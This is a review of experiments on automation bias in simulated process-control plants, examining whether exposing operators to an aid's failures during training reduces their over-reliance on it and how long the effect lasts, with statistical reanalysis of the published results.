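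Manzey and colleagues estimated that about 20 correct diagnoses were needed to make up for the one early failure. The figure is approximate because nobody rated their trust when AFIRA had been right 20 times. Participants rated it at the end of the third block, after 15 correct diagnoses, and not again until after AFIRA's second failure.

The slow recovery matches the results of an earlier experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, published in 1992. (John Lee is not the Lee who repeated the pump experiment in 2020.) As Yang and colleagues describe it, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to manual or automatic control. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply at each fault.

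Lee and Moray described the pattern with a time-series model, which in simplified form is:

**trust now = φ × trust after the previous trial + effect of the plant's output − effect of any fault**

Here φ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much trust carries over from one trial to the next. If φ is 0.8 and a fault lowers trust by 10 points, 8 of those points are still missing one trial later, 6.4 after two trials, about 3.3 after five and about 0.1 after 20. The loss is largest right after the fault and shrinks by the same proportion with each trial.

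The model uses only the previous trial. *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) explains that Lee and Moray tried adding earlier trials, but this did not improve the fit. Earlier trials still affect trust, because trust after the previous trial partly reflects all the trials before it. Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, also reports that the effects of temporary and continuing faults spread over several trials.

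Trust does not always recover, however. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave people recommendations in a 300-trial colour-identification task and changed the reliability of the advice during the task. In one condition, reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers report in Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* that users never regained their trust, even as the aid became perfect. An aid that is wrong half the time at first is very different from one that fails once, but a trainer who stages many failures could cause lasting rather than temporary distrust.

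### Checking did not fall back

The early failure's effect on checking did not fade as trust in AFIRA returned, which suggests that distrust alone did not determine how much people checked. Over the 20 correct diagnoses, people who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. The difference was statistically significant, and there was no sign that it changed from block to block.

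If each diagnosis needed three readings, the 20 diagnoses would require 60. With a gap of 5.4 percentage points, people without an early failure would have skipped about five of them, and the others between one and two. The extra checking added little time, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to decide on a diagnosis.

Manzey and colleagues concluded that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. This may be right, since people who begin a job by opening every reading may keep doing so out of habit after their suspicion has gone. But the early-failure group's trust, though it recovered, stayed lower than the other group's throughout the reliable period, and its checking stayed higher. A simpler explanation is that the lower trust could by itself have caused the extra checking, as Lee's dissertation reports that operators monitored automation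 more often when they did not trust it.

The verification scores were also close to their maximum. A person who already opens 97 per cent of the necessary readings can hardly open many more, and might become somewhat less wary before skipping any. The verification score could therefore have missed a gradual loss of vigilance, while the ten-point trust scale had room to show one.

Checking also held steady among the people without an early failure, who skipped a few readings at the start and continued at about the same rate. So the early failure made people check more from the start and for the full two hours, rather than preventing a later decline.

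### Who followed the final diagnosis

At the end of the session, 11 of the 88 participants followed AFIRA's wrong advice:

| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (one block of 30 minutes) | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 (four blocks of 30 minutes) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Both session lengths | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

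As a group, the people who had experienced an earlier failure made 2 commission errors, compared with 9 among those who had not. Manzey and colleagues tested this difference with a chi-square test, which gave a value of 5.10. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 2.4 per cent of the time, below the usual limit of 5 per cent.

That test somewhat overstates the evidence when there are so few errors, because it compares whole-number counts with a smooth curve. The standard continuity correction reduces the chi-square to about 3.74 and raises the probability to about 5.3 per cent, just over the 5 per cent limit. Fisher's exact test, which does not use the curve, gives 4.9 per cent, just under it. If one more person in the early-failure groups had followed the wrong diagnosis, even the uncorrected test would have given a probability above 5 per cent. The result is best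 read as moderate evidence of a benefit.

Almost all of the benefit comes from the short sessions. After five correct diagnoses, participants made six errors without the early failure and none with it, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. After 20 correct diagnoses, they made three errors without it and two with it, which is no evidence of a benefit. The second comparison is more relevant to most trainers, because they care about the long run.

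These results are still too weak to conclude that the protection wore off within two hours. The groups are too small to establish that the benefit was greater in the short sessions (an exact test of the difference gives p ≈ 0.16). The gap also narrowed more because the people without an early failure improved, from six errors to three, than because those who had one got worse, from none to two.

The improvement is odd because a longer run of good advice should have made people more careless. Manzey and colleagues expected it to, but they found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses. Practice may have had the opposite effect, since someone who has managed 20 faults knows the plant better than someone who has managed five and may spot a strange reading more easily. In the first experiment, people diagnosed faults by hand faster in the last block than in the first, although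 they had used AFIRA in between. A long period with a reliable aid may give people more reason to relax but also make them better at recognising its mistakes, and the second experiment could not separate these effects.

### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues use a model with two feedback loops to explain how people adjust to an aid. In the positive loop, correct advice increases trust, and people who trust the aid put less effort into checking it. Skipping a check saves work and, because the aid is usually right, rarely has bad consequences. This reward makes the next check easier to skip. The researchers compare the process to "learned carelessness", an idea from earlier work on cognitive models.

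The negative loop begins when the aid fails. The person trusts it less, checks it more, and is less likely to miss a later failure. Manzey and colleagues assumed that this loop would be much stronger than the positive one, so that one failure would outweigh many successes.

Trust ratings fell immediately after a single wrong diagnosis from AFIRA and recovered only after a long run of correct ones. Yang and colleagues also found that a failure changed trust more than a success did. Their aid failed much more often, in 10 to 30 per cent of trials.

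For checking and errors, the experiment supports only the negative loop. People checked more after a failure and, with the reservations above, made fewer errors. If the positive loop also affected checking, they should have checked less as correct diagnoses accumulated, but their checking did not measurably decline over two hours. They also made no more errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. Manzey and colleagues' claim that both loops determined checking and the risk of errors therefore goes further than their data.

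The positive loop may need longer than an afternoon to develop. The researchers point out that such effects usually develop over months and years in real work, and that a laboratory study has to compress them into a few hours. The participants were also being paid to follow a recent instruction to check every diagnosis. The same people might have developed more careless habits after half a year without an experimenter nearby.

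The negative loop depends on the operator finding out that the aid has failed. In AutoCAMS this takes about a minute, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. In a plant where a wrong repair causes damage only weeks later, or where someone else deals with the consequences, an operator could follow bad advice many times and count each time as a success. The aid's failures would then strengthen the positive loop.

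### Three routes to a commission error

The researchers used questions at the end of the session to sort the 11 commission errors by cause. Six people had skipped at least one necessary reading, so they had never seen all the evidence against AFIRA. This incomplete checking is the cause that most resembles complacency.

The other five had opened everything they needed. One of them could correctly report all the contradictory readings but had followed AFIRA anyway and could not give a clear reason. This is discounting, in which a person knows the contrary evidence but gives it too little weight.

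The remaining four had looked at the readings without taking them in. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied, but it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall how two critical readings related to each other, although the log showed that he had opened both. Of the 77 people who caught the mistake, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

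The recall questions are better evidence than the timings in the first experiment, but participants answered them after making the decision. A participant might have noticed the low flow, failed to see its significance, and later remembered it as normal because AFIRA's diagnosis implied that it was. The error would then be one of interpretation or memory rather than attention. The operator orders the wrong repair in either case, but the distinction may matter to someone designing a course, since attention and interpretation require different exercises.

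*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a recent ethics article, calls automation bias "weak" when people follow an aid without consulting readily available evidence, and "strong" when they follow it despite knowing of contrary evidence. By these definitions, incomplete checking is weak and discounting is strong. The four people who looked without taking anything in fit neither definition, because they consulted the evidence but never became aware of what it showed. The article associates weak automation bias with negligence, but it would be hard to call operators negligent when they carried out every check their instructors had asked for.

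### Which routes an early failure can close

Neither paper reports whether the two people who erred despite an earlier failure had opened all the readings, so the published totals fit more than one account of how that failure affected people. If both had opened them all, six of the nine errors in the other groups followed incomplete checks and three followed complete ones. An early failure that only made people check fully would have prevented those six and left about three, close to the two that occurred. If both had skipped readings, five of the other groups' errors followed complete checks, compared with none in the early-failure groups, which would suggest that the failure also made people pay closer attention.

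Experiencing a failure can most plausibly prevent errors that come from incomplete checking. People opened more of the necessary readings after an early failure, just as they had after wrong diagnoses in training, and a person who opens them all cannot make this kind of error. This would prevent only some errors, though. Across the two experiments in the 2012 paper, 13 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading, and the other 16 had opened them all.

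Seeing the aid make a mistake should in principle reduce discounting too, because it gives people a reason to put less weight on the aid's next diagnosis when the readings contradict it. But a single case in 88 people is too little to test this on, and discounting may be unusually rare in AutoCAMS because anyone who understands its readings can tell whether a diagnosis is right. Evidence is often less clear in real work. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft although the feel of the controls contradicted it. Operators can more easily explain away evidence that depends on feel or judgement, and remembering an earlier failure might have more effect in those cases.

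The effect on looking at readings without taking them in is the hardest to predict. Someone who once found a reading that contradicted AFIRA knows what a contradiction looks like and has some reason to expect another, which could keep them thinking about what each reading means. But a long run of correct diagnoses also makes checking routine. Someone who has opened the same tank level and flow rates 20 times, and found them normal every time, may keep opening them with little thought. Exposure to the failure would then have kept them checking, but without the attention that makes checking useful.

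The long sessions are weakly consistent with this worry. In the second hour, people who had experienced the early failure still opened nearly all the necessary readings, but two of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Two errors are too few to prove anything, and either person may have skipped a reading on that one occasion. A better test would compare how long people with and without an earlier failure spent on each reading when AFIRA gave its final diagnosis. In the first experiment, people who noticed the contradiction differed on this measure from those who did not. In the second, the researchers compared only the total time people took to decide, and only for correct diagnoses.

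## Testing operators one week after training

The Berlin group studied training with wrong diagnoses and training with missed faults in separate experiments, so any comparison between them is indirect. In the experiment with missed faults, the test came within hours of the training. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell included both kinds of training in one experiment and waited a week before the test. Their 2016 paper, *Experience of automation failures in training*, appears in the University of Fribourg's *Publications*. Sauer and Wastell had earlier helped to develop the simulation on which AutoCAMS is based.

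### Three kinds of training, two kinds of failure

The 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process plant with an automatic system for detecting, diagnosing and repairing faults. The system worked perfectly for one group. For the second group it detected faults but was prone to misdiagnose them, and for the third it was prone to miss them.

The test lasted three hours and contained both kinds of failure, so everyone met at least one kind that had not occurred in their training:

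| Aid used in training | Failure already familiar at the test | Failure new at the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reliable | None | False diagnosis and miss |
| Prone to false diagnoses | False diagnosis | Miss |
| Prone to misses | Miss | False diagnosis |

This design can help distinguish two accounts of what operators learn from failures in training. If they learn general caution, both groups that experienced failures should handle every failure in the test better than the group whose aid never failed. If what they learn is specific to the function that failed, as Bahner and colleagues concluded, each of those two groups should do better only on the failure it experienced in training.

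Groups of this size can reveal only large differences. Suppose 12 of 15 people in one group followed a wrong diagnosis. Fisher's exact test would find a significant difference only if 5 or fewer of the 15 people in another group followed it.

### Training on misses did not protect against wrong diagnoses

People who had trained on misses showed very high automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test. They accepted its wrong advice even though they knew from experience that the aid could fail. This result fits the account in which people learn about one function at a time, and general caution can't explain it.

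People trained on misses may learn that the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, but also that any diagnosis the system gives is correct. This is an interpretation of the result, and the experiment did not establish it.

It also explains less than it first seems to. People who trained with the fully reliable aid saw nothing but correct diagnoses too, and slightly more of them. The training in the Berlin experiment with missed faults can serve as an illustration. There the warned group saw ten correct diagnoses, while the exposed group saw eight correct diagnoses and two misses. A simple way to estimate the chance that the next diagnosis will be right is Laplace's rule of succession:

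**estimated chance = (correct diagnoses seen + 1) ÷ (all diagnoses seen + 2)**

The rule gives 11 ÷ 12, or about 92 per cent, after ten correct diagnoses and 9 ÷ 10, or 90 per cent, after eight. Someone who judged the diagnoses only by their record would trust them a little less after training on misses. That record can explain why such training doesn't protect people against wrong diagnoses, but not why it would make people more vulnerable to them than training with a perfect aid would.

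Very high automation bias in the group trained on misses doesn't show whether that training increased the bias. If the group trained with the reliable aid was just as biased, operators learned nothing about diagnoses from the misses. Training on misses made operators more biased if the reliable-aid group was less biased, and that increase would need a separate explanation.

One possible explanation is that people who have learned to watch for unannounced faults spend so much effort on the quiet periods that they have less left for checking diagnoses. The Berlin results count against this, because students who had experienced misses monitored more between alarms without checking diagnoses any less. Another is that people who have learned to worry about silence are relieved when an alarm comes with a diagnosis, and take it as proof that the aid is working this time. Lack of skill is a less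 likely cause, since a trainee who notices a fault the aid missed presumably has to diagnose it by hand, and so gets more practice at diagnosis than someone whose aid never fails.

The result also qualifies the popular comparison of this kind of training to inoculation. In his slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens recommends exposing trainees to a first failure as an "inoculation", so that a failure in real use will not be their first. But for the people who trained on misses, the wrong diagnosis in the test was still the first they had encountered, and their training seems not to have protected them against it.

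### Trust converged during the test

The three kinds of training produced different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test. Lee and Moray's model of trust would predict roughly this result even if nobody forgot anything from the training.

In the model, a fraction φ of a person's trust carries over from each trial to the next. Two people who go through the same test meet the same events. If those events affect both people equally, they cancel out when one person's trust is subtracted from the other's, and only the carried-over part of the original difference remains:

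**difference after n trials = φⁿ × difference at the start**

With φ at 0.9, a trust gap of 20 points shrinks to about 7 points after ten trials and to 2.4 after 20, as recent shared experience gradually outweighs the different histories. This assumes that the events affect everyone equally, which is doubtful because Manzey and colleagues found that a second failure lowered trust less than a first one. People who had already experienced a failure in training may therefore have lost less trust when it occurred again. If they had begun the test with less trust than the others, this would have closed the gap sooner.

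Operators who trust automation equally may not check it equally often. Wickens notes that trust, an attitude, is often only weakly correlated with dependence, a behaviour. People use automation they distrust when they are overloaded or when a supervisor requires it, and they sometimes do a task that they would trust the automation to do because they enjoy the work. A trainer who judged a course by a trust questionnaire could therefore conclude that its effect had worn off when trainees were still checking more, or that it had worked when they were not.

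Some evidence suggests that behaviour, too, depends more on the aid's present reliability than on its reliability in training. In a related experiment published in 2017, Chavaillaz and Sauer trained 40 people for three hours with a system that was either 100 or 50 per cent reliable, then tested them for two and a half hours with a system that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. The system's reliability in training had no strong effect on performance or complacency, but people were complacent when the system was highly reliable during the test.

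That is discouraging for failure exposure as a training method, because an aid that fails half the time gives trainees plenty of failures to learn from. However, the operators in this experiment could choose among six levels of automation, so they could respond to a poor system by taking over some of its work instead of checking it more closely. Most of them seldom changed level and settled on one that relieved them of most tasks but left them the decisions.

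### Wrong advice and missing advice at a first failure

Across the whole 2016 experiment, automation bias led to far more errors when the aid diagnosed a fault wrongly than when it missed one. This doesn't necessarily mean that wrong advice is the more dangerous failure, because the same people experienced both kinds, and anyone who has just seen an aid fail is likely to be more alert the next time.

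The Berlin experiment with missed faults shows how much the order of failures can matter. The warned group's omission errors fell from 8 in 10 at the first miss to 2 in 9 at the second, and 74 per cent of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. The wrong diagnosis therefore looks more than three times as dangerous as the second miss, but no more dangerous than the first.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) argue that earlier research on decision aids had confounded the kind of failure with how much people expected it. They designed an experiment to separate the two. Participants controlled a simulated environmental process, and those with a decision aid first completed several trials in which it performed perfectly, so that they came to depend on it. The aid then failed without warning, giving one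 group wrong advice and another group none. Neither group had experienced an earlier failure that might have put it on guard. A control group worked without an aid throughout, which provides a baseline for unassisted performance.

While the aid was correct, people diagnosed faults faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. Both kinds of failure made all three measures worse. Accuracy fell somewhat when the advice was missing and much more when it was wrong.

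This is the better evidence that wrong advice misleads more people than missing advice, because the difference cannot come from one group having been forewarned. It also agrees with the 2016 result, although that experiment controlled expectation less well. But the 2015 experiment compared wrong advice with *missing advice*, while Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell compared it with *missed faults*. An operator whose aid offers no diagnosis may still know that something is wrong with the plant, whereas one whose aid misses the fault may not.

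Wickens and colleagues treat the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency. The division is convenient, but complacency can also play a part when people follow wrong advice. Incomplete checking preceded nearly half of the commission errors in the later Berlin experiments.

### Why wrong advice misleads more people

When no diagnosis appears, the operator still has to find the cause of the fault. They check the readings and work through the possible causes, perhaps slowly and out of practice. The main effect is lost time, with some extra mistakes. A wrong diagnosis, however, seems to solve the problem, and after a long run of correct advice the operator has little reason to question it.

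A wrong diagnosis can also affect how the operator interprets the evidence. All three routes to a commission error that Reichenbach and colleagues identified depend on the operator having advice to accept. A low nitrogen flow is a clue when there is no diagnosis on the screen, but an operator can mistake it for normal when the diagnosis implies normal flow, as three of the Berlin participants did.

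People do not always follow wrong advice, though. In the 2025 experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid named Caskade recommended manoeuvres and gave the worse recommendation on eight trials. Participants complied on 56.6 per cent of those trials, compared with 75.3 per cent of the trials on which Caskade was right, so they evidently noticed some of its errors.

Simple alerting systems show a similar ranking for almost the opposite reason. Wickens and colleagues note that false alarms from such systems cause more trouble than misses do. People who hear too many false alarms lose trust in the system and begin to ignore the true ones, which is known as the "cry wolf" effect. Wrong advice from a normally reliable aid does harm because people still trust it. More distrust would therefore help with the wrong diagnosis but make the cry-wolf problem worse, so a trainer cannot treat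 the two as the same weakness.

### When silence is the harder failure to catch

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) reports the reverse order for 19 participants who searched images for rare cancers using a computer aid that gave cues. They missed the fewest cancers when the cue was correct, more when it was incorrect, and the most when there was no cue. A wrong cue may at least keep a person searching the image, whereas an image without a cue can easily be mistaken for a healthy one.

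The conflict with the process-control results is smaller than it looks if operators catch failures by noticing that something is out of place. An empty space where they expect a diagnosis shows them that the aid has failed, but a wrong diagnosis looks like a correct one, and an alarm that fails to sound looks the same as a healthy plant. On this account, wrong advice and unannounced faults should be hard to catch, while missing advice should be easier. The first miss in the Berlin experiment fits, since it fooled about as large a share of the unprepared students as the wrong diagnosis did. Participants in the 2016 experiment made far fewer errors on misses, which fits less well unless they learned quickly from the early misses, as the Berlin students did. No experiment has yet compared a wrong diagnosis, a missing diagnosis and an alarm that fails to sound as first failures in the same plant.

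The type of failure that leads the highest proportion of operators into error does not always cause the most errors overall. Suppose that an aid handles 1,000 faults, misses eight and diagnoses two wrongly. If operators overlook 20 per cent of the misses and follow 75 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, they will make on average 1.6 omission errors and 1.5 commission errors. The damage per error may also differ. A wrong repair in AutoCAMS requires only some extra manual control, while an unnoticed fault continues to develop. In a plant where a wrong repair opens the wrong valve, the commission error could be more serious.

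Wickens and colleagues conclude that designers should make an aid show when its advice is less certain, so that people know which advice to check. Some wrong diagnoses would then look different from correct ones. Wickens later reviewed 15 studies of automation transparency, which includes showing how certain the advice is, explaining the aid's reasoning and giving access to the raw data. Twelve found that transparency reduced the problems caused by automation failure, and none found that it increased them.

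The Caskade experiment is less encouraging. When the aid was wrong, people with the transparent version complied 60.6 per cent of the time and people with the ordinary version 51.3 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data favoured no difference over a real one by only about two to one, so they do not show that transparency did harm, but they give no sign that it helped people reject bad advice. A confidence display also depends on the aid estimating its own uncertainty correctly. If a broken sensor sends a plausible but false value, the aid may be wrong and still highly confident, and the operator will again have to find the mistake from the other readings alone.

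## How long the effect lasts and how firm the evidence is

In these experiments, the longest gap between failures in training and the test was a week, so trainers have to judge how long the benefit will last from short experiments. Where a table cell compares two figures, the first is for the people who had experienced failures.

| Experiment | Failures experienced | Time to the test | People per group | Trust | Checking | Errors |
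|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses in training (2006) | Rare wrong diagnoses | Test phase after training | About 12 | – | Checked diagnoses more fully; no more monitoring between alarms | 21% of all participants followed a wrong diagnosis |
| Bahner and colleagues (2008) | 2 missed faults | Same day; first miss after 9 correct alarms | 11 or 12 | – | 19.06 against 14.43 clicks a minute between alarms; no difference on diagnoses | First miss: 2 of 11 against 8 of 10. Second miss: 2 of 11 against 2 of 9. Wrong diagnosis: no difference |
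| Manzey and colleagues (2012), short sessions | 1 wrong diagnosis | 30 minutes, 5 correct diagnoses | 22 | – | – | 0 of 22 against 6 of 22 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012), long sessions | 1 wrong diagnosis | 2 hours, 20 correct diagnoses | 22 | Lower, then slowly recovering | 97.4% against 92.0% of necessary readings | 2 of 22 against 3 of 22 |
| Three kinds of training (2016) | An aid prone to wrong diagnoses or to misses | 1 week | About 15 | Differences disappeared during the test | Very high automation bias on wrong diagnoses after training on misses | More on wrong diagnoses than on misses |
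| Changed reliability (2017) | An aid that was right half the time | Separate test session | About 20 | – | No strong effect | No strong effect |

The evidence comes from five experiments by research groups in Berlin and Fribourg. The short and long sessions were part of the same experiment. Counting papers would overstate the evidence, because the Berlin group published two of its experiments twice.

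### How long trust, checking and errors stay changed

In the Berlin experiment with an early failure, trust was still lower than in the comparison group after 90 minutes and 15 correct diagnoses, when participants last rated it before the aid failed again. In the 2016 experiment, trust in the three groups converged only during the test, so the groups presumably still differed when the test began, a week after training. If so, a difference in trust can last through a week without the aid, then disappear within three hours of using it.

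Elapsed time may therefore matter less than how many times people see the aid work. If trust takes about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, as Manzey and colleagues estimated, an operator might regain full trust within a shift if the aid correctly diagnoses 20 faults in that time, but might take a year if it diagnoses only 20 a year. The experiment can't confirm this, because its participants always saw the diagnoses in quick succession.

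Checking stayed higher throughout the two-hour sessions. After training with missed faults, people monitored more between alarms for the hour or so that the experimenters measured. No one has shown that experiencing failures keeps checking high for even a day, although the 2016 experimenters tested people after a week.

Evidence that omission errors stay rarer extends only a little over an hour into the test, and for commission errors it extends only 30 minutes after an early failure. Studies have compared errors as late as two hours after an early failure and a week after training, but neither comparison established a lasting reduction.

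A difference between groups can also disappear because the other group catches up, as the warned group did at the second miss, even if the exposed group has not become more complacent. To find out how long the training effect lasts, experimenters would have to keep the comparison group from experiencing a failure until the final test.

No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have followed people for weeks or months after exposing them to an aid's failures. Trainers also cannot safely borrow a figure from another field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. It also notes that early interactions with a system strongly shape later behaviour, which fits the Berlin result but does not show how long the effect lasts.

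### Diagnostic skill after weeks and months

Researchers have followed people for much longer on the Cabin Air Management System, the simulation from which AutoCAMS developed, though without a decision aid. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people at a British university for about six hours. Some learned to follow a fault-finding guide step by step, and the rest learned how the plant's components affect one another. The researchers tested them after training, and eight months later retested the 17 who were still available, none of whom had practised in between.

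After eight months, participants' first diagnoses were wrong for 18.2 per cent of faults, compared with 13.1 per cent at the first test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had learned procedures took about 40 seconds longer than before to identify a fault, while those who had learned how the plant works were almost as fast as before. Overall, participants controlled the plant better, although they did worse on the faults they had practised most. They improved on the hardest faults, possibly because the researchers' questions about those faults after the first test had prompted them to think about solutions.

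This is encouraging, but participants had the fault-finding guide beside them both times, and the sample was small. The researchers put the statistical power of their analyses at between 0.12 and 0.52, which means that even the best one had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect of a given size.

Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues (2010), in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, tested 40 students on the same simulation immediately, two weeks and six weeks after training. Diagnosis was generally poorest at two weeks and had improved by six, while control of the plant was best at two weeks. These results don't measure how quickly people forget, because each test also gave participants practice, the unfamiliar faults changed from test to test, and participants could consult a manual. Participants may also have shifted effort between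 diagnosis and control.

Comparing two kinds of training after the same delay avoids most of these problems. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, did this with 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies. During a four-hour course, about half spent 25 minutes learning six rules of thumb for diagnosing faults and controlling the plant, while the others heard about the selection of astronauts. A week later, the trainees who had learned the rules diagnosed faults better, but they were more tired and did worse on the secondary tasks. Both the benefits and the drawbacks of a short lesson can evidently still be present after a week.

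### Keeping a skill and keeping a habit

These studies tested whether people could still diagnose a fault when they had to. An operator with a decision aid already has a diagnosis on the screen and has to choose to check it. People tend to lose a skill when they stop using it, but they are more likely to lose the habit of checking while they are using the aid, because each correct diagnosis from the aid makes the next check seem less necessary.

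Eight months away from the plant is therefore a hard test of diagnostic skill, but it barely tests whether operators keep checking the aid's diagnoses. Eight months of working with an aid that is always right would test both. Operators who kept checking would keep practising the skill, while those who stopped would gradually lose it.

Checking the aid's diagnosis also depends on diagnostic skill. An operator who has forgotten which flow rate distinguishes a blocked valve from a broken sensor can open every reading and still accept the wrong diagnosis. Diagnosis was also slower in the eight-month study, and if working out the cause takes 40 seconds longer than it used to, an operator has more reason to accept the aid's answer. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell note that people generally forget step-by-step procedures sooner than continuous control skills, and verifying a diagnosis is largely a step-by-step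 procedure.

Their participants also opened flow meters more often than at the first test (2.41 times a minute, up from 2.10) and visited the maintenance screen less often (0.21 times, down from 0.32). So how often people check each display can change over several months even when their accuracy does not fall measurably. No aid was advising the participants, so we can't tell from this whether they would have checked one more or less.

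### How precise the estimates are

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true difference. To compare percentages from two small groups, Newcombe's method starts with a separate interval for each group.

At the first missed fault, 8 of 10 warned participants made an omission error, which is compatible with a true rate of 49 to 94 per cent. Among the exposed participants it was 2 of 11, compatible with 5 to 48 per cent. The observed rates, 80 and 18 per cent, differ by 62 percentage points, and the method combines the distances from each rate to its limits:

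**lower limit = 62 − √((80 − 49)² + (48 − 18)²) ≈ 19 points**

**upper limit = 62 + √((94 − 80)² + (18 − 5)²) ≈ 81 points**

The same method gives the other intervals for errors below. Those for checking follow from the published group averages and F statistics.

| Outcome among people who had experienced failures | Estimated difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Omission errors at the first miss | 62 points fewer | 19 to 81 points fewer |
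| Commission errors, both session lengths | 16 points fewer | 2 to 30 points fewer |
| Commission errors, two-hour sessions only | 5 points fewer | 25 points fewer to 16 points more |
| Necessary readings opened, two-hour sessions | 5.4 points more | 1.2 to 9.6 points more |
| Clicks per minute between alarms | 4.6 more | 0.02 to 9.2 more |

The reduction in omission errors is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Counting the participants missing from the published figures in the way least favourable to the exposed group gives an interval of 7 to 72 points. The reduction in commission errors could be large enough to greatly improve an operator's safety record or too small to notice. Its interval only just excludes zero, which agrees with the exact test reported earlier.

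The comparison after two hours is even weaker. Only three of the 22 people who had not experienced an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis. Even if nobody in the early-failure group had followed it, Fisher's exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.23, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The experiment therefore could not have shown a statistically significant benefit at two hours.

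By the standard formula, an experiment needs about 75 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in errors from 20 to 5 per cent, and about 200 per group for a fall from 20 to 10 per cent. Groups this large are expensive when every participant must first learn to run the plant; Manzey and colleagues paid each of their students €70.

Small groups also make it hard to show that training has no effect. After training with missed faults, the commission errors were divided almost equally between the groups. If the split was 9 of 12 against 8 of 11, the confidence interval for the difference in proportions extends to about a third in either direction. The claim that such training does nothing to prevent commission errors therefore rests more on the groups' similar amounts of checking beforehand than on the error counts.

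Significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. The experiment with an early failure recorded only 11 commission errors, so its result could be significant only if the split between groups was at least as uneven as 9 to 2. Any significant result therefore had to show a difference of at least 16 points, even if the true benefit was only 8.

### One critical failure per person

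The early-failure experiment recorded only one yes-or-no result per participant for whether they followed bad advice at the end. The verification score in the long sessions averaged each person's checking over 20 diagnoses, so it could reveal a five-point difference among 44 people when the error counts could not.

Adding more failures per person would not solve this, because people handle the next failure differently once they have seen one. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) analyzes the general problem mathematically. Estimates of an algorithm's effect on people's decisions can be biased when earlier advice changes how they respond to later advice. In the paper's model of growing automation bias, the estimates become more distorted as the experiment gets longer. Using a single critical failure per person avoids some of this problem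 but provides very little data.

The result also depends on a single fault. In four Berlin experiments with similar plants and students, the share of aided participants who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis in the test ranged from about 20 to 74 per cent. That range is wider than the 16-point benefit attributed to an early failure. The procedures differed in several ways, but some wrong diagnoses may also be more believable than others. An experiment with one final wrong diagnosis cannot average out differences between faults, although it can average out differences between people.

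### Replications and later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated any of the five experiments exactly. The best-supported finding is that people check diagnoses more fully after the aid has given a wrong one. The Berlin group found this both after failures in training and after a failure at the start of work. The evidence for fewer omission errors comes from one experiment, as does the evidence for fewer commission errors. The 2017 experiment, in which training with an unreliable aid had no strong effect, comes closest to a failed replication, although its operators could also respond by changing the level of automation.

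No meta-analysis of failure exposure seems to exist. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Wickens and others, but it concerns how much of a task the automation performs. A meta-analysis could combine few of the existing results because the experiments measured different errors after different kinds of failure.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, which suggests that some groups of operators may begin with less bias for training to remove. However, the count gives small studies the same weight as large ones, and it does not show whether training reduces the bias.

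Newer experiments are a reason to be cautious about the trust results. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), about 80 people used automation that became either more or less reliable. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups or from one block of trials to the next. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), participants received immediate feedback on their performance. The automation's initial reliability affected their trust, but trust then fell whether the automation became more or less reliable.

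The two experiments show that trust doesn't always follow an aid's record closely. They do not contradict the Berlin findings, because neither tested a single failure by an otherwise perfect aid. The estimate of 20 correct diagnoses comes from one group of 22 people using one aid, and there is little reason to expect the same number in a control room.

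## Training against automation bias in other tasks and with AI advice

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Yet they also described exposure to automation failures, a kind of training, as promising. The word "prevent" explains part of this conflict, because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. People in the AutoCAMS experiments who had experienced failures still made errors.

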